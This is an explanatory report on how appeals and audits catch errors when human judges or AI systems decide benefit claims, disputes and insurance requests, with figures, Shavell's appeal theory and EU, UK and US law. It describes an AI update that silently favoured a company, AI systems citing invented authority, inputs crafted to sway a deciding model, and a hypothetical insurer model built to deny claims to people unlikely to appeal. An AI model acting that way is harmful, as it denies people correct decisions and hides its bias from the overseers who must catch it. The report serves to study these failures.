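Fourteen judges used the wrong date to decide where the two people lived, and GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. One sentence of guidance on which date counts might have prevented about half the mistakes by both the judges and GPT-4o. GPT-4o also cited a poorly fitting case from Hawaii in six of its 21 wrong decisions, while only one of the 26 judges who departed from the expected law in South Dakota cited it.

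Large groups of judges can share an error too. When the SSA analysed its disability decisions, it found that nearly all adjudicators had similar trouble applying certain policies, which Ray and Lubbers take as a sign that the policies were unclear. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that models changed their answers to the same question, which suggests that an AI system's mistakes can also be scattered. An agency therefore has to find out whether mistakes are shared or scattered among its adjudicators, both human and AI.

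### An update that favoured the company

A 2026 experiment with real consumer complaints showed how much can depend on the choice of AI model and version. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, an online platform where randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. In the experiment, described in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, researchers gave AI models 99 of these disputes and the same decision rules as the jurors.

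ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in three disputes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Claude's total was closer to the jurors'. The two models therefore disagreed on at least 11 disputes, and if each dispute has one right answer, they made at least 11 mistakes between them. The experiment can't show which model made more mistakes, because it had no independent way to tell who should have won.

The researchers then ran the same disputes through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. It reached the same outcome as Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99. Of the 11 outcomes that changed, ten went from a consumer win to a company win and one went the other way. The company's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%.

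One of the disputes concerned a charge of about $60 on a card the customer had not used since 2022. Lemon had no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so. It reasoned similarly in the other disputes where the decision changed, requiring documentary proof from whoever made the claim and reading unclear contract terms in the company's favour.

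Whether a stricter approach to proof is right depends on the rules that govern the dispute. The problem is that nobody responsible for those rules decided to make the approach stricter. If a company with 10,000 similar disputes installed the update and saw the same pattern, about 1,000 customers would lose cases they would have won under the previous version, and about 100 would win cases they would have lost.

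The article doesn't report running either version twice, which would have shown how many answers change without an update. However, if the 11 changes were random and equally likely to go either way, ten or more would go the same way only about 1% of the time.

The article's three authors also have a stake in the subject. Federico Ast founded and runs Kleros, William George directs its research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. They recommend replacing single models with panels of several, which resembles the panels of human jurors Kleros already offers. They have released their data, so others can check the counts. Wolters Kluwer's article also warns that if a company knows a particular version tends to favour it, the company has a strong incentive to name that version in its contracts.

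Models can differ even more on other questions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether to advise breaking a contract for a more profitable opportunity when the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline test, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were advising one party rather than judging between two, but an agency that switched from one of these two models to the other could change its decisions far more than if it replaced a few judges.

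### How the mistakes of people and AI show themselves

Some causes of error affect only people or only AI, while others affect both but show up differently in their decisions.

| Cause | Signs in human judges' decisions | Signs in an AI system's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More mistakes late in the day or under a heavy workload | None, since software does not tire |
| Mood | The same judge treats similar cases differently on different days | No moods, but the same file may get different answers on different runs |
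| Ideology | One judge's grant rate stays far from that of colleagues with similar cases | The whole caseload leans one way, and a different model may lean the other |
| Misread rule | Mistakes on one point by one judge, or by nearly all of them if the guidance is unclear | Mistakes in every case that depends on the rule |
| Missing data | Mistakes where the judge did not notice the gap and ask about it | The same wrong result for everyone with the same gap in their records |
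| Invented authority | Rare, and usually copied from a party's documents | Reasons that cite a case or rule nobody can find |
| Version change | A new judge decides differently, but only in that judge's cases | Results shift across the caseload on the day of the update |
| Input written to sway the system | Skilled advocates win more often than their cases deserve | Similar wording turns up in many files that do unusually well |

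When one system decides every case, wording that sways it once may work for anyone who copies it.

Missing data can cause the same error in many cases, even without AI. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, suspended Child Benefit payments to people whose travel records suggested they had left the country. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Ireland, across the land border, looked as if they had never returned. A pilot had included an early check of payroll records for signs that people still worked in the UK, but HMRC removed the check before the full launch. In 59% of the matches that HMRC then investigated, the claimant turned out to be eligible or the case was dropped after payroll checks, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

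### Checks for clusters of error

Counting reversed decisions reveals repeated mistakes only if staff also record why each decision was wrong. In 2008 the SSA's Appeals Council began using a review tool that grew to more than 500 questions, and staff answer the ones relevant to each case. Analysts look for patterns in the answers using heat maps (tables that highlight unusual figures in colour) and software that groups similar cases. When they find something odd, a team reviews a sample of 60 or more cases with the same feature. If only a few judges have the problem, the council trains them on that point, and if nearly everyone has it, the agency can clarify the policy. Ray and Lubbers describe the system favourably, but Gerald Ray helped to build it. They also report that earlier quality checks, which relied on fairly small random samples, had done little to improve decisions.

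Staff need a follow-up sample because a search through many features will turn up some that look linked to errors only by chance. If they compare error rates for 100 features that have no effect, about five will still appear statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. They should therefore take new cases with the suspicious feature, re-decide them, and check whether the error rate is still high. With AI, they can also test whether the feature causes the errors. In Daniel's agency, they could remove the doctor's remark about good days from 20 wrongly refused files and run them again. If the refusals become grants, the remark was responsible. Staff can't repeat a judge's decision as cleanly, because the judge may remember the file.

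Random samples can miss a fault that affects few people. If the AI agency misread the files of only 50 claimants in 100,000, a random sample of 400 would have an 82% chance of including none of them. So staff should also pick cases from small groups that a system might handle badly, such as people with rare illnesses, foreign medical records or handwritten evidence.

Some faults begin with an update, and the agency can catch these by watching its grant rate. If it decides about 2,000 claims a week and grants 65% of them, it should expect the weekly rate to vary by about two percentage points by chance. If an update made the system refuse everyone with an illness that comes and goes, the rate would drop to 60%, and staff could see this within a week. But the rate would not drop if the system had misread those files from its first day.

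Before installing an update, the agency should run the old and new versions several times on a fixed set of closed cases and count the changes in each direction. An agreement rate is not enough, because it doesn't show which side the changes favour. In Lemon's disputes, the versions agreed on 89% of cases, but nearly all the changes favoured the company.

Software can also help check decisions. The SSA built a tool, Insight, that scans disability decisions and flags possible departures from policy and internal contradictions. In a study of about 50,000 cases, staff who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for staff who did not. The officials above them returned 12.6% of the users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the non-users' cases. Use was voluntary, so the people who chose it may already have been more careful. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The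 Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) found that the reviewing office had stopped tracking Insight's performance after five months and had never asked the agency's policy office whether the flags matched agency rules. If a checking tool applies a rule wrongly, it will miss the same mistake in every case, so people also need to re-decide a random sample of the decisions it did not flag.

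## Calculating how many wrong decisions an appeal system corrects

An agency that checks a random sample of its decisions pays for every check, including those that find no error. An appeal system costs money mainly when somebody appeals, and a wrongly refused claimant has more reason to appeal than a rightly refused one. Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, based a theory of appeals on this difference in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995).

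### Who has a reason to appeal

Ruth knows how long she can sit, but the official who refused her claim had to judge this from a file. Shavell argues that appeals use this kind of knowledge at low cost, because reviewers look only at cases where the loser sees a reason to complain. This would also explain why legal systems let losers start appeals instead of having higher courts pick the cases.

Ideally, everyone with a wrong decision would appeal and nobody with a right one would. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the condition for this. Let Rc be what people can expect to gain by appealing a wrong decision, Rn what they can expect to gain by appealing a right one, and c what an appeal costs them in money, time and worry. Only people with wrong decisions will appeal if

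Rc > c + fee > Rn

Suppose the benefit is worth $10,000, and the tribunal grants 80% of appeals from wrongly refused claimants and 5% of appeals from rightly refused ones. Rc is then $8,000 and Rn is $500. If an appeal costs a claimant $300 in time and medical reports, even rightly refused claimants have a reason to appeal. A $1,000 fee would raise the cost to $1,300, so only the wrongly refused would have a reason to appeal. If claimants needed a $9,000 lawyer, nobody would appeal. The agency could then pay $5,000 towards the lawyer, which would lower the cost to $4,000 and give only the wrongly refused a reason to appeal.

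No fee or subsidy can separate the two groups if the tribunal can't tell them apart. For example, if it granted 40% of all appeals regardless of merit, people in both groups would gain an average of $4,000 by appealing.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that this arrangement would not last. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, a reviewer who knows this can reverse every decision without reading the file. Once claimants notice, everyone will appeal, and the reviewer can no longer infer anything from the fact that someone appealed. Shavell had suggested telling appeal judges to ignore that fact, but Schwartz doubted that a rational judge would comply. Shavell answered that the teachers of civil procedure he had consulted thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps a legal error, for a judge to cite it as a reason for a ruling.

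The fact that someone appealed could still influence a judge who doesn't cite it. But real reviewers are unlikely to assume that every appellant is right, since about three quarters of American appeals fail (Shavell, 2010, *On the Design of the Appeals Process*). They are more likely to assume that appellants are wrong, as GPT-4o's tendency to uphold the war-crimes convictions suggests.

Schwartz also pointed out that Shavell let people choose whether to appeal but treated the number of cases at trial as fixed. People also choose whether to bring a case, so a court could discourage weak claims before the first decision. Leaving this out overstates the value of appeals relative to improving the first decision.

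### The threat of reversal

Appeals may also improve decisions that nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an adjudicator who wants to depart from the right decision but knows that either side can appeal. For example, the right award in a building dispute is $50,000, and an appeal costs each side $4,000. The arbitrator favours the builder and wants to award $70,000, but foresees that the customer would appeal against any award above $54,000, and so awards $54,000. The possibility of an appeal has reduced the error from $20,000 to $4,000 without an appeal taking place.

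This arbitrator only needs to care about the result and predict who will appeal, not fear a penalty. In a more realistic version, the arbitrator can't be sure who will appeal, so some appeals happen. A penalty for reversal, such as a lost pay rise, then brings awards closer to the right figure.

Shavell says the threat of reversal works less well for American disability benefits because usually only the claimant can appeal, so the threat discourages officials from wrongly refusing benefits but not from wrongly granting them. Shavell also compares appeals with random checks, which cost money even if every decision is right. Appeals are cheaper because they amount to "monitoring from below by an informed party", but either method can be better, depending on the costs and on how strongly each influences adjudicators.

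### Shavell's assumptions when AI decides first

With AI, the threat of reversal can influence only the people behind the system. An agency could make its vendor pay for each reversal, which would give the vendor a reason to find the cause. But anticipating appeals can also hurt claimants. Just as the arbitrator stopped at $54,000, an insurer could train a model to predict which patients will appeal and approve only their requests. The insurer would face few appeals and lose hardly any, while people too ill or too poor to appeal went without care.

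Repeated reversals don't always deter even human organisations from making the same decision again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) relays the account of a nursing-home operator who had to help residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, because insurers kept denying coverage even though the appeals succeeded every time.

Shavell's theory also depends on losers being able to tell that a decision was wrong. When AI makes the decision, people still know the facts of their own lives, but they may not know how the system interpreted them. Daniel, the claimant with multiple sclerosis, knows that he can't keep a job. If his letter says only that he is fit for work, he can't know that the system misread his doctor's remark about good days, and he may conclude that the rules exclude people like him. If wrongly refused claimants are no more likely to appeal than rightly refused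 ones, appeals find mistakes no better than a random sample would. Appeals also miss mistakes in the cases of people who lack the time or confidence to complain.

Another assumption is that improving trials "would require extra expenditure in every case," which is Shavell's reason, in a passage that Schwartz quotes, for arguing that appeals may be economical. This is true of judges, who need more time for each file to decide more accurately. With AI, an agency can pay once to correct a fault and improve every later decision the fault would have affected. Appeals therefore lose part of their cost advantage when AI decides first, and an agency should compare the cost of encouraging more appeals with the cost of testing its system better.

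### A formula for the final error rate

Whether appeals correct enough mistakes depends on five numbers:

- e is the error rate of first decisions.
- a is the share of wrong decisions that somebody appeals.
- b is the share of right decisions that somebody appeals.
- d is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision.
- f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a right decision by reversing it.

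The share of decisions that are still wrong after all appeals is

final error rate = e(1 − a·d) + (1 − e)·b·f

The first part of the formula is the number of wrong decisions that nobody corrected, and the second part is the number of right decisions that a reviewer changed to wrong ones. The table applies the formula to 100,000 cases decided by human judges and 100,000 decided by an AI system. The rates are invented for illustration and assume that the AI makes half as many mistakes as the judges, but that people are less likely to recognise its mistakes and reviewers are less likely to correct them.

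| | Human judges | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 10,000 (e = 10%) | 5,000 (e = 5%) |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 1,200 (a = 12%) | 250 (a = 5%) |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 960 (d = 80%) | 150 (d = 60%) |
| Right decisions appealed | 900 (b = 1%) | 950 (b = 1%) |
| Right decisions spoiled | 45 (f = 5%) | About 48 (f = 5%) |
| Wrong decisions after appeals | 9,085 | About 4,898 |
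| Final error rate | 9.1% | 4.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 48% | 16% |

Appeals correct fewer than one in ten of the human judges' mistakes, even though nearly half the appeals against their decisions succeed. Appeals correct only 3% of the AI's mistakes, but the AI still ends with about half as many wrong decisions because it made fewer to begin with.

For the human judges to match the AI's final error rate, people would have to appeal about 64% of the judges' wrong decisions instead of 12%. Even if reviewers corrected every wrong decision they saw, they would correct only 240 more, because nobody appeals 8,800 of the wrong decisions. Doubling the appeal rate for wrong decisions to 24% would instead correct 960 more.

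An appeal rate of 64% may also be impossible to reach, because claimants have no reason to appeal a decision that wrongly grants them benefits. If half of the judges' 10,000 mistakes are wrongly granted benefits, the appeal rate for wrong decisions would be 50% even if every wrongly refused claimant appealed, and the final error rate would be about 6%.

Appeals can also add more wrong decisions than they correct if the first decisions are very accurate. Suppose the AI's error rate falls to 1% and the other rates stay the same. It makes 1,000 mistakes, of which people appeal 50 and reviewers correct 30. People also appeal 990 of the 99,000 right decisions, and reviewers wrongly overturn about 50 of them. The agency ends up with about 20 more wrong decisions than it would have without appeals. If the other rates don't change, appeals add to the total whenever the AI's error rate is below about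 1.6%. The agency may still want to keep appeals, because they give people a hearing and can reveal a fault that affects many others. But it should have its reviewers work on overturning fewer right decisions.

The formula gives the same result for scattered mistakes as for a shared error like the one in Daniel's case, although an agency might reasonably prefer a higher error rate if the errors were spread more evenly.

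Agencies usually know how many people appeal and how many win, but they can't calculate a or b from those figures. An agency can estimate a and b by using blind re-decision and then checking which of the sampled claimants appealed. The tribunal that found 30 wrong refusals in a sample of 200 would need a larger sample, because at an appeal rate of 12%, only three or four of those 30 people would have appealed, too few for a reliable estimate.

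### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage shows how far apart the appeal rate and the success rate can be. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65, and more than half of its members now get their benefits through private Medicare Advantage insurers. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it.

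Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5%, up from 7.5% in 2019) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The insurers reversed at least part of their decision in about 380,000 of the appeals (80.7%).

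We can't tell how many of those 3.6 million denials were wrong. If only one in ten was, that would be about 360,000, nearly as many as the insurers reversed. If they were wrong as often as the insurers reversed appealed denials, it would be 2.9 million. The real number is probably lower than that, because people with strong cases should be more likely to appeal.

A reversal doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong, either. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid a further stage of review. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that rejected appeals go automatically to an independent reviewer, and that losing there harms the plan's public quality rating.

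KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a success rate of 67% for 2025, lower than in 2024. The fall may not be real, because the 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests to six large insurers. The 2025 appeal rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the government required insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals.

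Success rates also differ greatly between types of treatment. The table shows figures for care after a hospital stay, which KFF took from reports by the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
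| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals about skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, succeeded more than twice as often as the others. But people appealed these denials less often, so insurers reversed only a slightly higher share of them.

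HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that in June 2024 the contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all nursing-facility requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that decided requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* from Becker's. At that rate, whether a denied patient gets into a nursing facility depends almost entirely on whether they appeal.

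Comparing denials that involved AI with denials that did not would be useful, but nobody has published the share of Medicare Advantage denials that AI made or recommended. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes insurers' use of AI as growing. The government began a pilot this year to collect data for each plan and type of service, and expects to require such data from all plans in 2027. Unless insurers also record what AI contributed to each denial, the data won't show whether people appeal AI's mistakes less often than human reviewers' mistakes.

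### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit in Minnesota may reveal more about one system, a program called nH Predict. Families of UnitedHealth patients sued the company and naviHealth over the program in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the companies used it in place of medical professionals to deny care, knowing that it had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

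The companies deny this. A spokesperson told Becker's that the lawsuit had no merit and that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson called nH Predict a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need.

If the alleged 90% is a reversal rate, it covers very few cases. At an appeal rate of 0.2%, 20 of every 10,000 denials would be appealed and 18 reversed, and the reversal rate would not measure how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. The alleged appeal rate is far below the 18% that HHS OIG found for nursing-facility admissions, though the two rates may cover different kinds of denial.

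The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends partly on whether AI made the denials, which is hard to establish from a signed letter.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The *Order* (2026) also covers reviews of the program by the company's internal AI board and performance evaluations of the staff who recommend care. The company does not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program. The court cited a Senate investigation that found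 UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong or that the program caused them.

UnitedHealth had asked to begin with only the named patients' cases, but the court refused. The refusal matters because a reviewer who sees only one patient's denial can't tell whether the company's decisions changed when it introduced the program. The court postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. The case was still undecided in September 2026, when UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Almost three years after it began, the lawsuit had not established how many of the denials were wrong.

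### Why people don't appeal

An appeal can cost far more than its fee. Nursing-home patients who stay on while they appeal may have to pay for the extra days if they lose, and McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that this risk discourages appeals. Waiting for a decision can also cost money. People who appealed nursing-facility denials typically waited six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, by the nursing-home trade group AHCA/NCAL. Many of them were in hospital, where Medicare Advantage patients often pay a daily charge, but a patient who accepts a cheaper kind of care can leave at once.

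Others find the paperwork intimidating or face mounting bills. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age Americans with private insurance. About a fifth said an insurer had denied coverage to them or a family member in the past year, and only about half of those had appealed. Some who appealed said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send their unpaid bills to a debt collector while they waited. This appeal rate is much higher than the 11.5% in Medicare Advantage, but the groups differ, and respondents may remember the denials they fought better than those they accepted.

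These costs fall hardest on people with small claims or serious illnesses. For them, c is larger than Rc in Shavell's condition, so they don't appeal even if they are sure the decision was wrong. Others don't know they can appeal, or assume that a computer has no reason to make a mistake.

### Raising the appeal rate for wrong decisions

An agency wants to raise a without raising b as much. The best first step is a clear notice, which helps people judge whether they have a case. If Daniel's letter said "we refused your claim because your doctor wrote that you have good days", he could see the mistake at once. A rightly refused claimant who reads a clear reason may decide not to appeal. The notice should also give the deadline and explain how to appeal, ideally by returning a single form.

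Removing the fee encourages everyone to appeal, including people with weak cases. In Shavell's simplest model, the state should pay the whole cost of appealing, because the adjudicator then makes the right decision and nobody needs to appeal. When adjudicators can't predict who will appeal, subsidised appeals do happen and may cost more than they are worth. The case for charging nothing is strong for a disability benefit, because many claimants have little money and a wrong refusal seriously harms them.

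If an agency stops an existing benefit, it can keep paying until the appeal is over, so that claimants who need money for rent don't have to give in. But this also gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal. If the agency demands the money back from everyone who loses, people will again be afraid to appeal. It could instead recover payments only from people who appealed dishonestly. Continuing payments doesn't help new applicants like Ruth, who weren't receiving any.

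Automatic referral removes the need to ask for a review, but in Medicare Advantage it applies only after the insurer has rejected a first appeal, so the patient still has to start the process. It may also affect how insurers handle that first appeal. In 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic referral. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that insurers may check their denials more carefully when they know an independent reviewer will see them. The three programmes differ in other ways, so referral may explain only part of the gap.

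An agency should be careful about automatically referring every decision for review. If reviewers examined all 100,000 of the human judges' cases, with the same chances of correcting and spoiling a decision as before, the final error rate would fall from 9.1% to 6.5%. For the AI system, it would rise from 4.9% to about 6.8%, because reviewers would correct 3,000 mistakes but make 4,750 new ones. They might spoil fewer decisions in practice, since cases that nobody would have appealed are probably clearer. Even so, automatic referral works best for groups of cases in which the first adjudicator is often wrong, such as the files with conflicting medical evidence on which the invented tribunal's AI did badly.

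To find out which measures work, the agency can send a new letter to a random half of its refused claimants. If they appeal more often than the rest, it should check whether the extra appeals come from people who were wrongly refused. If the letter raises a from 12% to 20% and b from 1% to 2%, appeals would correct 640 more of the human judges' mistakes and overturn 45 more right decisions.

### Appeals written by AI

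AI can now do much of the work of an appeal for the person making it. Semuels (2026) writes in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* that insurers use AI to deny care and that patients can use it to contest those denials. Unell gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI scan. If a California regulator has already overturned such a decision, an AI model can reuse the regulator's wording in the patient's appeal.

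This could correct many more mistakes, because it makes appealing easier for people who are ill, busy or bad at writing. It could also overwhelm reviewers with weak appeals that look professional. It is unclear whether this is already happening in Medicare Advantage, because the latest appeal rate is for 2024 and the insurers' figures for 2025 leave out the number of appeals.

If AI raised the appeal rate from 12% to 30% for the human judges' wrong decisions, and from 1% to 10% for their right ones, the tribunal would receive 12,000 appeals instead of 2,100.

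| | Before AI-written appeals | After, with enough reviewers | After, with overloaded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 2,100 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance of correcting a wrong decision | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of spoiling a right decision | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 960 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 45 | 450 | 900 |
| Final error rate | 9.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

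With enough reviewers, the final error rate falls by one percentage point. If the reviewers have to rush, the rate rises instead, even though they correct more mistakes. A tribunal should therefore watch the time its reviewers spend on each appeal, as well as the number of appeals waiting.

Charging a fee would discourage weak appeals but also some strong ones. Refunding it to everyone who wins would make it fairer. Suppose AI has cut the cost of Ruth's kind of appeal from $300 to $20, and the tribunal charges a refundable $600. A rightly refused claimant, who has a 95% chance of losing, would pay an average of $570 in fees, which is more than the $500 they can expect to gain. A wrongly refused claimant would pay an average of only $120. Schwartz argued that the state can't charge more for bad appeals because it doesn't know in advance which ones are bad, but a refund avoids this problem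 because it depends on the result. However, many benefit claimants don't have $600 to risk, so this solution is better suited to commercial disputes.

The tribunal could instead screen appeals cheaply before giving any a full hearing. Shavell gives an example in which a full appeal costs society $100,000, a short screening costs $20,000, and correcting a decision is worth $250,000. The screening separates appeals with a 10% chance of success, which end there, from those with a 90% chance, which go on to a full appeal. The table shows the average gain or loss from each choice.

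| Chance of success before screening | Full appeal at once | Screening first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$62,500 | About −$12,200 | No appeal |
| 25% | −$37,500 | About +$3,400 | Screening |
| 80% | +$100,000 | About +$89,400 | Full appeal |

Shavell proposes letting appellants choose between screening and a full appeal, because they know most about their own chances. He expects many with doubtful cases to choose screening to save money, but they would no longer have that reason if AI could write a full appeal for almost nothing. A tribunal that receives many AI-written appeals would probably have to screen all of them. It should not screen them with the system that made the first decision, because that system would refuse Daniel again before any person had read his appeal.

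## Deciding whether a human must have the last word

An AI system refuses Daniel every time he applies, and he might expect the law to entitle him to a human decision eventually. Some legal systems provide for a human decision, but they differ on which decisions count as automated and whether the claimant has to request it.

### The European rule against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Someone who consented or signed a contract has the right to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. The rules are stricter for health data, so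 a European agency would probably need a specific law to let AI decide Daniel's claim.

Countries have different laws on when decisions can be fully automated. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows it only where officials have no discretion or judgement to exercise. Its law on social benefits allows it unless something about the case calls for an official.

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if a human signature were enough. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation that an official signs without reading the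 file could count as the decision. The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain in understandable terms which procedure and principles it had applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be. Daniel would learn from such an explanation that he lost because of the remark about good days.

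The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a ban with limited exceptions. The member states' governments appeared to drop this change in their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where those governments meet, kept the right but added that a company may automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it.

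EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Campaigners were still appealing to lawmakers on 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). For now, the original Article 22 remains in force.

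### The AI Act and its postponed rules

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its high-risk list includes AI that helps courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. Courts use the preamble to interpret the Act, but it creates no rights by itself.

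Most of the duties for these systems, including the duty to design them so that people can oversee them, were due to apply from August 2026. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, already in force, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. For systems already in use by then, the duties apply only after a significant design change, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a system in 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

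Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a decision seriously affects someone and is based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice, so it covers AI-assisted decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The claimant still needs some other right to get the decision changed.

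It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone it, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Until a court settles the question, an agency would be wise to give the explanation anyway.

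### Britain's shift to review on request

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets organisations automate serious decisions, but they must tell the person, let them comment, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data such as medical records. That rule would apply to Ruth and Daniel, although a law serving a substantial public interest can still permit automation. A decision counts as automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, so a quick signature should not be enough to exempt it from these rules.

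Britain's Social Security Act 1998, passed long before modern AI, lets a computer make a benefits decision if an official is responsible for the computer's operation. Many claimants have a right to a human decision only if they ask for one, and most people who receive wrong decisions may never ask.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and one AI-made refusal

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without "due process of law". It doesn't say who must decide. American courts work out what process a person should get with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The court weighed three factors:

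- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost because the court thought that disability decisions rested mostly on medical reports, which officials could assess on paper, and that he could get a full hearing and back pay later.

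Suppose an American agency uses the AI system that refused Daniel. As a new applicant, he might first have to show that he has a protected interest in a benefit he has never received, a point the Supreme Court has left open. If he can, the first factor favours him, because the benefit is worth $10,000 and he cannot keep a job. For the second, assume that 125 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong. If a person decided all 1,000 again, they would correct 75 of those mistakes, worth $750,000 to the claimants. They would also wrongly pay about 44 people, costing $440,000, and the work would cost another $200,000 at $200 a file. The total cost is $640,000, so the balance narrowly favours a human decision. Judges do not apply the test as arithmetic, but Daniel's lawyer would need evidence for figures like these.

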